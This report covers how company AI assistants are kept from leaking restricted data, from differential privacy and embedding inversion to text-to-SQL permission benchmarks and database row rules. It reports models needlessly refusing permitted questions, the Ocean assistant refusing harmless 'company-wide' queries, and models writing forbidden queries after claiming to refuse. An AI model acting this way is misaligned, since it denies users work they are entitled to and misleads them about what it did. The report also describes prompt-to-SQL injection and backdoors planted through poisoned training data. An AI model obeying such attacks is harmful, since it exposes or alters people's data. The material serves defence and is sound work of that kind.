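If ε and δ are both 0, the document makes no difference to the answers, so it can't help anyone. At ε = 0.1, its presence can make an answer at most 1.11 times as likely. The factor is 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a document is or isn't in the index. With ε = 2 and δ = 0, no answer can raise their confidence above 7.4/8.4, or 88%.

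A system can meet the condition by adding random noise as the model chooses each word. Choi and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, five retrieved passages and ε = 2. The share of answers containing the correct response fell from 27.2% to 3.0% on 200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 73.0% to 25.5% on 200 trivia questions.

Better methods could reduce that loss. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes one that privately selects the most frequent keywords in the retrieved passages and gives the model only those. With moderate privacy budgets, it outperformed a model that had no documents, but that is a low bar for a company search system. The difficulty is basic to company search because differential privacy hides the influence of any one document, and a question about the relocation policy needs an answer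 from one document. The exit interviews are a better fit, since a common theme doesn't depend on any one of them.

Budgets also add up, so under the simplest accounting, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, warns that a budget for one answer doesn't limit what a series of answers reveals. Zhang also warns that two systems with the same ε may protect different things. If twelve documents mention a colleague's illness, hiding the influence of any one document doesn't hide the illness.

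*Private-RAG* (2025) addresses the first problem by tracking a privacy budget for each document and permanently withdrawing the document once its budget runs out. The most useful documents would presumably be withdrawn first. Liu and colleagues report that the method answers hundreds of questions at an ε of about 10, where simple addition would give about 1,000. That ε still allows a factor of about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee by itself, although real attacks may achieve much less than the limit allows.

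Noise without a tight budget may do little. When Nguyen and colleagues added such noise to the system in their best setting, their attack's AUC fell only from 0.991 to 0.916.

### Turning embeddings back into text

*Embedding inversion* recovers text from embeddings, the lists of numbers stored in a search index. A company may protect this index less carefully than its documents because the numbers look meaningless. The attacker needs the embeddings themselves. Ordinary users of an assistant never see them, but a database administrator, a cloud provider, a thief with a backup or an analyst with permission to read the table that stores them might. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), published reconstruction attacks also require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access to the model is easy to get when the company uses a commercial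 one that anyone can pay to use.

The best-known early result comes from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), in which a trained model guessed the text behind an embedding, then improved the guess by comparing its embedding with the original. The model exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly two dozen words). It also recovered some information from texts of up to 128 tokens, but nobody had tested longer ones.

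Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same approach to newer commercial models. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and counted a recovery as exact if it matched the original, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The figures for Mistral's mistral-embed were 31.6% and 18.5%. The health-related instructions were short requests, not medical records, and many may have had predictable wording. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often names or numbers survived in inexact recoveries. A long passage from a contract should be harder to recover exactly, but an inexact recovery could still do harm if it included one correct salary.

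A document may still leak after it is deleted. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that some databases only mark a deleted embedding as removed, which leaves it recoverable until someone rebuilds the index.

Defences change the stored numbers while trying to keep search working. One proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret factor. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) dismisses this as ineffective in practice, because scaling changes an embedding's length but not its direction. Dividing each embedding by its length undoes the scaling. Adding noise also distorts the direction, but makes search somewhat worse. Encryption that preserves distances has better reported results. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, it reduced a score for how closely the recovered text matched the original wording from 83 to 12. But any scheme that preserves distances leaves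 a pattern that an attacker can learn.

### Geometric access control

*Geometric access control* uses such transformations to separate groups of readers as well as to disguise embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, November 2026) tested two published versions of it, a combination of the two, and a related encryption scheme.

The design assumes that a company trusts its own server but not the outside database that stores its embeddings. The server keeps a secret transformation for each access policy, such as "northern pay planners". It transforms every document's embedding before sending it to the database, and does the same with Ana's question. This is meant to match her question only with documents under her policy and to keep the database provider from learning the original embeddings.

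A rotation shows how this can work. Applying the same rotation R to a question embedding q and a document embedding p leaves the angle between them unchanged, so (Rq) · (Rp) = q · p and the ranking stays the same. If the two embeddings have different random rotations, their similarity falls close to zero. It typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, where d is the number of values in each embedding, or about 0.05 for 384 values.

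Another version adds a marker, a few extra numbers that all embeddings under one policy share. Markers for different policies are at right angles to each other. If embeddings have length 1 and the marker has length M, the similarities are

same policy: (q · p + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policies: at most 1 / (1 + M²).

Since q · p is never below −1, every document under Ana's policy outranks every other document if M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2. This holds whatever the documents contain, but it guarantees only the order. If Ana's policy covered three documents and the search returned ten, seven would be documents outside her policy unless the system also set a minimum similarity.

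Nouyep and colleagues tested the system on 3,600 medical documents, with 400 under each of nine policies. With ordinary embeddings and no filter, every question returned at least one unauthorised passage, and about 86% of all results were unauthorised. With the transformations, no results were unauthorised. The system was also as good at finding relevant documents as one that removed unauthorised documents before ranking.

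The other protections failed:

- **The original embeddings.** An attacker who had 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could estimate the transformation by simple linear regression. The embeddings recovered this way reproduced at least 80% of the correct top-ten results. Longer embeddings didn't make this noticeably harder.
- **Control over who can search.** With the same kind of pairs, an attacker could forge a question that worked under someone else's policy. This took 500 to 1,800 pairs when each policy had its own secret transformation, and more for longer embeddings. The marker design used one rotation for all policies, so an attacker could learn it from 200 to 300 pairs under their own policy and then needed a single pair from the target.
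- **Which documents belong together.** The database provider needed no pairs or keys for this. Standard clustering software sorted the stored embeddings into their policies almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance. Ordinary embeddings scored 0.00.

The clustering result is the most awkward for the design. Geometric access control is attractive partly because the database doesn't need permission labels, but the transformations make the groups visible anyway. The provider could notice a small, closely held group suddenly growing, though it wouldn't learn the group's name or what its documents contain.

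The first two attacks make the stronger assumption that the attacker is a legitimate user under one policy who colludes with the database provider to get pairs from another policy. Forgery also requires a way to send questions to the database without going through the trusted server. Nouyep and colleagues present this as a test of what protection remains once an attacker has such pairs. They didn't take the obvious next step of turning the recovered embeddings back into text. They know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they tested.

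Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server authenticate each transformed question before the database accepts it, which would block forged questions even from someone who had learned the transformation. Changing the secret transformations regularly would limit how many useful pairs an attacker could collect. Neither measure would hide the groups from the provider, and the researchers haven't yet tested either one. If the embeddings themselves must stay secret, they recommend considering cryptographic search instead.

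## Do language models respect permissions when they write database queries?

Tables are easier to protect than documents in one respect, because a query names the tables and columns it will read and software can check it before any data leaves the database. Some designs leave this check to the model that writes the query. The company puts Ana's permissions in the prompt, along with her question and the descriptions of the tables, and tells the model to refuse anything she isn't allowed to see. The assistant uses a service account that can read every salary, and the database has no row-level security, so only the model can keep Ana from seeing the rest of the table.

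This design is easy to add because it needs no change to the database, but it can fail in two ways. Suppose Ana asks what an engineer earns on average, and the model writes a query with no condition on region. Nothing else filters the rows, so the database averages salaries across all regions, and Ana gets a figure she isn't allowed to have. A query that breaks the policy is a *violation*. If she instead asks what an engineer earns on average in the north, she is allowed to read every row the answer needs, but the model refuses because the prompt describes salaries as restricted. This is a *needless refusal*, which researchers usually call over-refusal.

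A useful test has to report both permission violations and needless refusals, because a model can avoid all violations by refusing every request, or all needless refusals by answering every request.

For rules about tables and columns, Fei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, give an exact definition. Each permission is a combination of a table, a column and an operation, such as reading or changing data. If Π is the set of permissions that Ana has, and Perm(Y) is the set that a query Y needs, the query complies when

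Perm(Y) ⊆ Π,

meaning that she has every permission the query needs. Ana might have permission to read the salary column but not to change it, for example.

### An early test

*SecureSQL* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives 57 databases security conditions in plain language, such as a rule that people's ages and places of birth are sensitive. About half of its 932 samples of questions and queries leak protected data. A model reads the condition and the question and must reply with either a query or a warning.

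The best of 15 models, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B, correctly judged whether a sample contained a leak 61.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Five undergraduates, who judged 100 samples each, averaged 94%. Qwen caught 51.3% of the leaks and cleared 72.0% of the harmless samples. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without worked examples in its prompt, caught more of the leaks (83.4%) but cleared fewer of the harmless samples (37.2%).

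Many of the leaks were indirect, which made the test harder. Suppose Ana may see average pay in the southern region but not individual salaries. If ten southern engineers average 50,000, and the nine besides Tom average 49,000, then Tom earns

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000 = 59,000.

Even if a rule allows only average salaries to be shown, the results of several queries can together reveal one person's salary. Most models missed this kind of leak more often than they missed direct requests. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), which proposes training models to protect private data, likewise found that smaller models often relied on surface clues and missed what a whole conversation revealed.

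Misleading messages had a worse effect. Song and colleagues added four kinds to the questions, and GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 83.4% to between 21.9% and 39.8%, depending on the kind. For every leaking sample, at least one of the four kinds succeeded against each of the six models in this part of the test. The models are now old, but an employee who receives a refusal can still try again with different wording.

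### A second model, or more training

Song and colleagues wrote their conditions as sentences, so people had to decide whether a query broke them. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026; first posted October 2025) used formal database permissions instead. The researchers created four roles for each database in two standard text-to-SQL collections, Spider and the harder BIRD. One role could read everything, and the other three could read some tables, some columns of every table, or very little. Software then worked out which questions each role could answer, producing about 19,600 labelled questions from Spider and 35,800 from BIRD.

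The researchers compared three designs. In the simplest, one model read the policy and either refused or wrote the query. In the second, one model wrote the query and another, the *verifier*, checked it against the policy. The third used *fine-tuning*, or further training, on examples of permitted and forbidden questions.

With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the single-model design refused 76.2% of the forbidden questions in BIRD. Adding a verifier raised this to 94.7%, and the share of refusals that were correct rose from 64.9% to 77.5%. In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles Ana's question, a user who could see employees' names and departments but not their pay asked for the average salary in each department. The single model wrote the query, but the verifier detected the salary column and blocked the query. A finished query lists its columns, so checking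 it is probably easier than predicting which columns a question will need.

Klisura and colleagues describe the verifier's advantage as consistent, but their results include an exception. They summarise each design by its F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of refusals that were correct and R is the share of forbidden questions that the system refused. When GPT-4o mini had worked examples in its prompt, adding the verifier lowered its F1 from 0.832 to 0.775 on Spider and from 0.780 to 0.720 on BIRD. The choice of verifier mattered too. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B checking Spider queries that GPT-4o mini had written without examples, 47% of the refusals were wrong.

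Fine-tuning worked best when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training data. After training on Spider, the small model Mistral 7B had an F1 of 0.933 on new Spider questions, the highest in the main comparison, but only 0.663 on BIRD. A company that fine-tuned a model would probably have to train it on the company's own tables and roles, and retrain it as they changed.

Longer policies made all three designs less reliable. The F1 of the two-model design fell from 0.904 with policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.690 with policies of about 22,700, which is a worry for large companies with many roles and tables. It is unclear whether the extra errors were mostly leaks or needless refusals, because the paper's figures contradict each other. It reports that the two-model design leaked in 33% of cases under the longest policies, but also that the design refused 97.4% of forbidden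 questions.

Smaller models such as Mistral 7B also sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. An application that runs any SQL it finds in the reply would leak the data despite the refusal.

### What newer models changed

Klisura and colleagues tested small models. Fei and colleagues tested 13 models, including two of the strongest from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, which has longer table descriptions and some requests to change data. A language model proposed roles for the 53 databases, and four people with experience of databases and access control reviewed the roles. This gave 21,502 pairs of a role and a question.

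The table shows violations first and needless refusals second, each as a percentage of all questions.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17.0 / 10.4 | 29.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 12.2 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 0.7 | 17.8 / 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 7.7 / 1.8 | 13.3 / 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 2.1 / 2.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 26.8 / 6.1 |
| Snowflake Arctic-R1 7B | 48.7 / 0.1 | 65.1 / 0.1 | 82.0 / 0.3 |

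A model should refuse about 50% of the questions in Spider and 66% of those in BIRD, so one that ignored the policy and answered everything would have those violation rates. Snowflake's small text-to-SQL model came very close to them. Without any access rules, it answered more Spider questions correctly than GPT-5 did (78% against 74%), so being good at writing SQL evidently doesn't make a model follow permissions.

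The general-purpose models improved a great deal between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. Size doesn't fully explain the gain, since GPT-5 mini's violation rates of 3.6%, 12.7% and 19.7% on the three collections were not far behind GPT-5's. But the gain was much smaller on LiveSQLBench, and the rates are higher when calculated over forbidden questions alone. GPT-5 failed to refuse roughly 5% of these questions in Spider and 16% in BIRD.

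GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more than a year old, and stronger models have replaced them. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on DEPUTYBENCH suggest that current models would do better here too, although that test was small and covered agents' behaviour more broadly, not just the SQL they write.

**Some violations expose no restricted data.** Fei and colleagues count any query as a violation if the model should have refused, even if the query reads only permitted columns. On BIRD's 1,534 questions, GPT-5 mini averaged 194 violations. In about 69 of them, it tried to read a real column that was closed to the role. In nearly all the others, it used permitted columns to answer a question it should have refused. For example, if Ana couldn't read salaries at all, the model might average job grades instead and present the result as pay, which would mislead her without exposing restricted data. Some of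 these queries may have been legitimate, because the test judges each question by the permissions needed for one reference query, and a different query might answer the question with permitted data.

On these figures, GPT-5 mini tried to read forbidden columns for at most about 7% of forbidden questions. If employees asked 10,000 questions a month and 2% were forbidden, the model would write up to about 14 queries a month that expose restricted data unless something else stopped them. The number would be higher if some employees were trying to get past the rules.

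**Hiding forbidden columns from a model can increase violations.** Describing only the columns that the user may read reduced violations for four of the five models that Fei and colleagues tested on BIRD. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2's coding variant fell from 49.9% to 40.1%. But GPT-5 mini's rate more than doubled, from 12.7% to 26.8%, and its attempts to read real forbidden columns rose from about 69 to 144, even though the prompt no longer described those columns. A column name like "salary" is easy to guess. Perhaps GPT-5 mini was more likely to refuse when the prompt showed that a column existed but the user wasn't permitted to read it.

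**Training can teach a model to refuse too much.** Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-based SQL model on Spider, which cut its violation rate there from 50.4% to 5.6%. But needless refusals rose from zero to 20.4% of all questions, and the share of permitted questions it answered correctly fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. On BIRD, the same model also replaced most of its violations with refusals, many of them needless.

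These results all concern tables and columns, but Ana's restriction is on rows. Fei and colleagues ran a small trial of row restrictions with 134 questions on five databases. GPT-5 violated the restrictions in 2.2% of cases and refused needlessly in 9.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.8% and 9.9%. The reported scores imply that only about a third of the cases were permitted, so each model refused more than a quarter of the questions it was allowed to answer. With either model, Ana would be more likely to be refused a northern average she is entitled to than to receive southern salaries. The trial is too small to support further conclusions.

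### When someone makes the query hostile

Apart from the misleading messages in SecureSQL, these tests involve users who ask plain questions and accept the answer. A user may instead try to control the query.

In *SQL injection*, an old attack on websites, a site pastes a visitor's text into a query and the database treats part of that text as a command. Developers usually prevent this by sending the text separately from the query, so that the database handles it only as data. This doesn't work for an assistant that writes queries, because the user's words are supposed to determine what the query does.

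Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, named the new version *prompt-to-SQL injection*. They built a job advertisement website with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software. The chatbot's database login let it read and change every table. With LangChain's standard prompt, a visitor could delete a table, change another person's details or list everyone's data just by asking the chatbot.

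The researchers then added rules to the prompt that forbade such requests, but found ways around them to both read and change data. All but one type of attack succeeded in all 30 runs. The exception, an indirect attack through text stored in the database, succeeded 60% of the time against a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question. The attacks also worked with every other model they tried that could write usable SQL.

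Those success rates are for models from 2023, and newer ones may resist better. But any application that runs whatever the model writes still has the same weakness. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes the same route from user to database, and notes that an attacker doesn't need to know SQL because the model translates plain-language requests into SQL.

Pedro and colleagues tried four defences on a realistic application:

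- They reduced what the chatbot's database login could do.
- They rewrote queries before the database ran them.
- They used another model to look for attacks.
- They put the data a user might need into the prompt beforehand, so that the chatbot didn't have to query the database for it.

In preliminary tests, the defences were effective and the delays acceptable. The first two defences can work even when an attacker has completely misled the model. Loading data into the prompt beforehand works better for a user's own profile than for a large salary table, which may not fit.

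A model can also write harmful queries because an attacker tampered with its training data. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual word. An attacker can plant one by adding training examples that pair questions containing the trigger with harmful SQL. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) showed that training data poisoned this way could plant backdoors in text-to-SQL models without hurting their performance on ordinary tests. A later survey, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), describes TrojanSQL, an attack framework that adapts the harmful SQL to the user's question and the database's structure so that the query still runs without errors.

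Ana's company might face this risk if it downloaded a free text-to-SQL model or trained its own on examples from the internet. Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't help, since ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger. Inspecting each query before it runs is more promising, because the harmful part has to appear in the SQL. Restricting the login's permissions would also limit the damage from a query that passed inspection.

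### What a model can add to the database's own checks

Klisura et al. and Fei et al. argue, with good reason, that a system works better when its model knows the permission policy. Neither paper proposes that the model replace the database's permission checks.

When a database rejects a query, the error message may not show Ana what she could ask instead. A model with her permissions in its prompt could explain that she can see only northern salaries and offer her the northern average, labeled as such.

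A data agent that knows the policy also avoids wasted work. Agents that receive an error often rewrite the query and try again, even though rewriting it can't give the user permission. Klisura and colleagues simulated 2,000 requests with up to three retries each. An agent that checked the policy first made 2,734 model calls and took 0.5 seconds on average to respond, compared with 5,168 calls and 4.4 seconds for one that didn't.

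The best reason to have a model check permissions is that it can consider what a series of queries would reveal together. If Ana may see average salaries in the south, a check of tables and columns will allow both of the queries that together expose Tom's salary. Song and colleagues added a second model that reviewed the conversation step by step before the database ran the query. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, detection of leaks that depended on this kind of inference rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Overall accuracy reached 72.3%, far below the undergraduates' 94%. Detection fell from 78.9% to 73.4% for leaks that depended on something the user already knew, because the model had no access to that information.

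For simple table and column rules, though, a model is a poor choice as the only barrier. Fei and colleagues used ordinary software to check whether each generated query complied. The software extracted the query's tables and columns and compared them with the role's permissions. A company can run the same check on live queries. The check doesn't become less accurate as the policy grows, and its result depends only on the query, so a user can't get an exception by arguing for one.

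A model-side check also puts a second copy of the policy in the prompt, and that copy can become outdated, just as a search index's copy of access control lists can. If Ana moves to the southern team and nobody updates the prompt, the model will refuse questions about her new region and still write queries about her old one. The application can avoid this by reading her current permissions from the database each time she asks a question.

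## Can the database enforce permissions whatever query the model writes?

Ana's row rule can't work if the assistant signs in with a service account, because every employee's query then arrives under the same login. The company can let that login read every row, in which case the rule restricts nobody, or no rows, in which case the assistant can't answer questions about the data.

Companies could give each employee a database account, but Oracle (2026), in a technical brief on its product Deep Data Security, explains why they avoid this. They already manage staff accounts in a separate sign-in system and would have to keep the two in sync. Applications also keep a *pool* of open database connections and lend each one to whichever request comes next. Ana's question may use a connection that served a director a second earlier, so her identity has to be sent with each query.

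Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails* describes what can happen otherwise. The software consultancy had given Ocean, its AI assistant for staff, a tool that ran any single read query and rejected anything that changed data. Later the company moved its peer reviews into the same application. The chief executive asked whether Ocean could now reveal them, and nobody was sure. Staff tested this on demonstration data by asking Ocean to list the active reviews with their feedback and scores. Ocean returned all of it, plus the reviewers' names, which staff hadn't requested.

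Ocean's queries went straight to the database, so they bypassed the application's permission rules even though nobody had tricked the model. The rules still worked for people using the application's ordinary screens.

### Passing the identity separately from the query

Suppose that the salary table has five rows:

| login | region | salary | tax_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| ana | North | 46,000 | 1001 |
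| maya | North | 50,000 | 1002 |
| leo | North | 54,000 | 1003 |
| tom | South | 59,000 | 1004 |
| ines | South | 66,000 | 1005 |

Google's *parameterized secure views* let one database login serve every employee and still return different rows to each. A view is a stored query that other queries can treat as a table. An administrator at Ana's company could write this one:

```sql
CREATE VIEW my_salaries WITH (security_barrier) AS
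SELECT login, region, salary
FROM salaries
WHERE region = $@user_region;
```

The `$@` marks a blank that the application fills in for each request. The view leaves out `tax_id`, so no query against it can return a tax number. Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* sets out the procedure, which for Ana would go like this:

1. The administrator creates the view, and a database role that can read the view but not the salary table behind it.
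2. Ana signs in to the assistant, and the application looks up her region.
3. The model writes a query, perhaps one as broad as `SELECT * FROM my_salaries`.
4. The application sends the database the query and, as a separate argument, the value `North`.
5. The database puts the value into the view's condition and runs the query.

Ana gets the rows for herself, Maya and Leo. If the model adds `WHERE region = 'South'`, she gets nothing, because a row would have to be in both regions at once. In general,

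rows the query can use = rows the policy permits ∩ rows the query asks for,

and the model controls only the second set.

An attacker might write a query to get around the view, so Google adds restrictions. The database rejects a query that calls the same interface again, since the inner call could supply another region. It also blocks certain extensions that open a new database session. The `security_barrier` option applies the view's filter before any row reaches a function chosen by the query's author, because that function could copy out the values it receives. By default, users can't ask for a query's execution plan, which can give hints about hidden data.

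Google Cloud's *Parameterized views overview* describes a similar feature in another of its databases, Bigtable. If the application doesn't supply the identity value, the query fails with an error, which is safer than running the view with no filter.

The application is the weak point because the database can't check that `North` is the correct value for Ana. If a bug attaches `South` to her question, she gets southern salaries. A careless developer could also let the model fill in the region when it calls the query tool, which would again let the model decide which salaries Ana can see. The application should take the region only from Ana's sign-in.

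### Sending the database proof of identity

Oracle's Deep Data Security, released in 2026, requires less trust in the application. When Ana signs in, the company's identity provider (the service that handles staff sign-ins, such as Microsoft Entra ID) issues a signed token with her name, roles and other details. The assistant's database driver, the library that sends its queries, attaches the token to every query, even on a shared connection. The database validates the token, finds the rules for Ana's roles and rewrites the query to apply them. According to Oracle's *Deep Data Security FAQ* (2026), the assistant's own login needs no permission to read any table.

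The rules are called *data grants*. Using the syntax in Oracle's *Fine-Grained Data Authorization*, Ana's company could write two:

```sql
CREATE DATA GRANT hr.north_pay
  AS SELECT (ALL COLUMNS EXCEPT tax_id)
  ON hr.salaries
  WHERE region = 'North'
  TO north_pay_planner;

CREATE DATA GRANT hr.own_record
  AS SELECT
  ON hr.salaries
  WHERE login = ORA_END_USER_CONTEXT.username
  TO employee;
```

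The first lets northern pay planners read the northern rows without the tax numbers. The second lets every employee read their own record in full. Ana has both roles, so if the model writes `SELECT * FROM hr.salaries`, she gets this:

| login | region | salary | tax_id |
|---|---|---|---|
| ana | North | 46,000 | 1001 |
| maya | North | 50,000 | NULL |
| leo | North | 54,000 | NULL |

`NULL` is SQL's marker for a missing value. Ana can see the tax number in her own row but not in the other two, so the permission applies to individual cells.

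Oracle's `USE DATA GRANTS ONLY` setting makes the database apply a table's grants however the table is accessed, including through views. Oracle gives the example of an employee, Emma, who may read only her own row of a five-row staff table. Without the setting, she gets all five rows when she queries a view of that table, because the view uses its owner's rights instead of hers. An old reporting view could expose salaries in the same way, despite a correct rule on the salary table, and a model that lists the available tables may well find that view.

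Oracle also lets an application pass a plain user name without a token, mainly for simple or test systems. The database then depends on the application to pass the right name, as it does with Google's views. Oracle calls the performance overhead of Deep Data Security negligible but gives no figures, and says it depends mostly on how a company writes its rules.

### Where these controls are available

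Google introduced its secure views in AlloyDB, its own version of PostgreSQL, with a first preview (a version offered before general release) in April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *release notes* (2025). Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL release notes* (2026) show that Google has since extended them to two more databases.

| Database | Control | Announced status |
|---|---|---|
| AlloyDB | Parameterized secure views | Preview in April 2025, open without sign-up from September 2025 |
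| Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL | Parameterized secure views | Preview on 12 June 2026 |
| Cloud SQL for MySQL | Parameterized secure views | Preview on 13 July 2026 |
| Spanner | Parameterized secure views | "Coming soon" in April 2026 |
| Bigtable | Parameterized views | Documented, for text values only |
| Oracle AI Database 26ai | Deep Data Security | Included in the Free, Standard and Enterprise editions |

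Even with the right database, the assistant must pass on the user's identity. Google's text-to-SQL tool, QueryData, began supporting the views in AlloyDB in April 2026 and in Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL in June. It added support for MySQL that summer.

Oracle's first release worked with two identity providers, Microsoft's and its own, and with drivers for Java, Python and .NET. In May 2026 the company was still adapting its hosted servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Oracle has since extended the controls to one of those servers, to Select AI, its natural-language query tool, and to data in remote databases. A company that uses another database or driver may therefore have to rely on older row-level security and use its own code to pass the user's identity to the database.

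### A correct filter can give a wrong answer

Ana now asks for the average salary in the company. The model writes `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM hr.salaries`, the database filters the rows, and the result is

(46,000 + 50,000 + 54,000) / 3 = 50,000.

The company's true average is 275,000 / 5 = 55,000. If the assistant presents the northern average as the company's, Ana may plan next year's pay using a figure 5,000 too low.

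Hidden cells cause a less obvious error. Suppose Ana asks how many northern employees have no tax number on file. The query counts the `NULL` values and returns two, although the company has tax numbers for all three employees. Oracle provides a function that distinguishes hidden values from missing ones, and an application can use it to print "not available to you" in the hidden cells. The function only checks cells in returned rows, so it can't detect rows that the filter removed.

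When a user's permissions limit the data behind an answer, the assistant should state the answer's scope: "The average of the three northern salaries you can see is 50,000. Your access doesn't cover other regions, so this is not a company average." The application should add this statement, using the policy that the database applied, because a model may omit it or get it wrong.

The system shouldn't report how many rows it hid, since that number may be confidential too. If a table holds five disciplinary cases, "two records withheld" would reveal that two of them matched the query, even to a user who couldn't read the details. A standard line under every answer, such as "based on the records you may see", avoids this because it appears whether or not the filter removed anything.

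After Evil Martians restricted Ocean's access, Ocean started to treat words like "all" and "company-wide" as attempts to get around the rules, and refused harmless questions. The developers changed its instructions so that "all" meant all the rows the user is allowed to see. That made Ocean useful again, but a user who can see only the northern region's rows could mistake their average for the company's unless the answer also states its scope.

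Changes to data can also fail silently. If an agent tries to correct a salary that its user isn't allowed to edit, Oracle's database skips the row and raises no error, according to *About Data Grants*. The agent should check how many rows changed before reporting that the correction succeeded.

If Ana has a good reason to see the real company average, the company can write a small trusted procedure that reads all five salaries and returns only the average, 55,000. Oracle supports this by raising the procedure's rights for one operation, and SQL written by the model can't trigger that increase.

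### Other limits on the query

A read-only login is worth having, but it only prevents changes to the data and doesn't restrict who can read it, as the peer reviews showed. It also has to stay read-only. In April 2026 Google added a setting to Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL that makes a session read-only and prevents later commands in that session from turning writing back on.

Ordinary column permissions are less precise than Oracle's cell-level controls, because they let a login read either every value in a column or none. That works for tax numbers if the assistant never needs them. Masking is weaker, and Oracle warns that it can still expose patterns. If software hides salaries only when it displays the result, a query can still sort employees by their real salaries, which reveals who earns most.

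Some databases have no row rules. Ocean runs on one of these, SQLite, which also lacks separate roles for users, so Evil Martians built their check into the application. The application parses each query and lists its tables, much as in the test by Fei and colleagues. If the policy restricts any rows or columns of one of those tables, the application rejects the query and directs the model to a simpler tool, which applies the user's own filter. Ocean can't access a table without a policy, so forgetting to classify a new table can't expose its data.

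This kind of check must interpret a query exactly as the database will. Ocean's parser uses PostgreSQL's grammar, which differs from SQLite's, so its developers limit Ocean to a tested subset of SQL that both share. Otherwise the parser might classify a query as harmless when it does something else in the database. When the team repeated its peer-review test, Ocean listed two assignments the user was allowed to see, left out the feedback and scores, and told the user what it couldn't show.

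A query can satisfy every permission and still take far too long to run. If a model's query doesn't specify how two tables of 100,000 rows relate, the database may pair every row of one with every row of the other, which makes ten billion pairs. Ocean returns at most 500 rows, but such a cap doesn't always reduce the work, since a query that sorts or adds up its rows has to process them all first. Only a time limit reliably stops such a query. Ocean's code contains a five-second limit, but the developers had switched it off while they waited for a bug fix. They considered this acceptable for an internal tool and warned others not to copy it in products for customers.

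Google Cloud offers settings to limit time, rows and size. Its page is inconsistent about whether the row and size limits apply to one of the query interfaces, so customers should test them.

### Free SQL or a menu of approved queries?

A company can also stop the model from writing SQL. Developers write a set of queries in advance, and the model picks one and fills in the blanks. Google Cloud's *alloydb for agentic apps whitepaper* describes templates that tie a type of question to a fixed query. In its example, a property search for homes near good schools, someone has to decide what counts as "near" and "good". Ana's company has the same problem with "average pay", which might or might not include bonuses. A template sets the definition once, and a specialist can review it before anyone uses it.

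Query templates don't enforce permissions by themselves. If the approved query is "average salary in region X" and the model chooses X, it can choose `South` even if Ana isn't allowed to see that region. The database still has to apply Ana's row rule, or the application has to supply the region from her sign-in.

The main drawback of limiting a model to prepared tools is that people ask questions nobody prepared for. For their own assistant, Evil Martians considered a separate tool for each kind of question and found that every new question would need another tool or another blank to fill in. They also built a version that generated tools automatically from the permission rules, then deleted most of it because it was harder to audit than the rules it was supposed to protect. Oracle, which sells the alternative, likewise argues that restricting agents to prepared interfaces makes them less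 useful, and slower when a task needs several calls.

Combining unrestricted SQL with a restricted tool seems the best choice for most companies. Ocean writes unrestricted SQL over staffing data that all employees may see, and uses the restricted tool for peer reviews. This takes more steps. In one test run, a question that combined a review assignment with project dates needed six tool calls, where unrestricted SQL could have used one joined query. Oracle's (2026) presentation on its own agent service describes a similar arrangement, in which a company can limit some roles to named reports and let others ask open questions. Ana's company could use the menu only for salaries and let the assistant write its own queries about office space.

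### What the database can't prevent

The database enforces the policy as written, including any mistakes. In Oracle's syntax the `WHERE` line is optional, and a grant without one covers every row. If an administrator forgets the line in the planners' grant, Ana can read all five salaries. Her other grants can't correct this, because Oracle adds grants together, so another grant can only widen her access.

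Row rules stop protecting data once a query has returned it. Snowflake released a preview of a spreadsheet assistant in November 2026, and Snowflake's *All release notes* (2026) specify that its queries run under the user's own role, so row and masking rules limit what reaches the spreadsheet. The user can then email the file to anyone. An agent misled by a planted instruction could do the same, unless the company closes its outbound channels.

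Permitted answers can also add up to a forbidden one, as when two averages gave away Tom's salary. Totals have the same weakness, even for large groups. Suppose Ana may see pay totals for a region of 200 people, who earn 10,000,000 between them. If the 199 who joined before this year earn 9,941,000, Tom, the only new arrival, earns

10,000,000 − 9,941,000 = 59,000.

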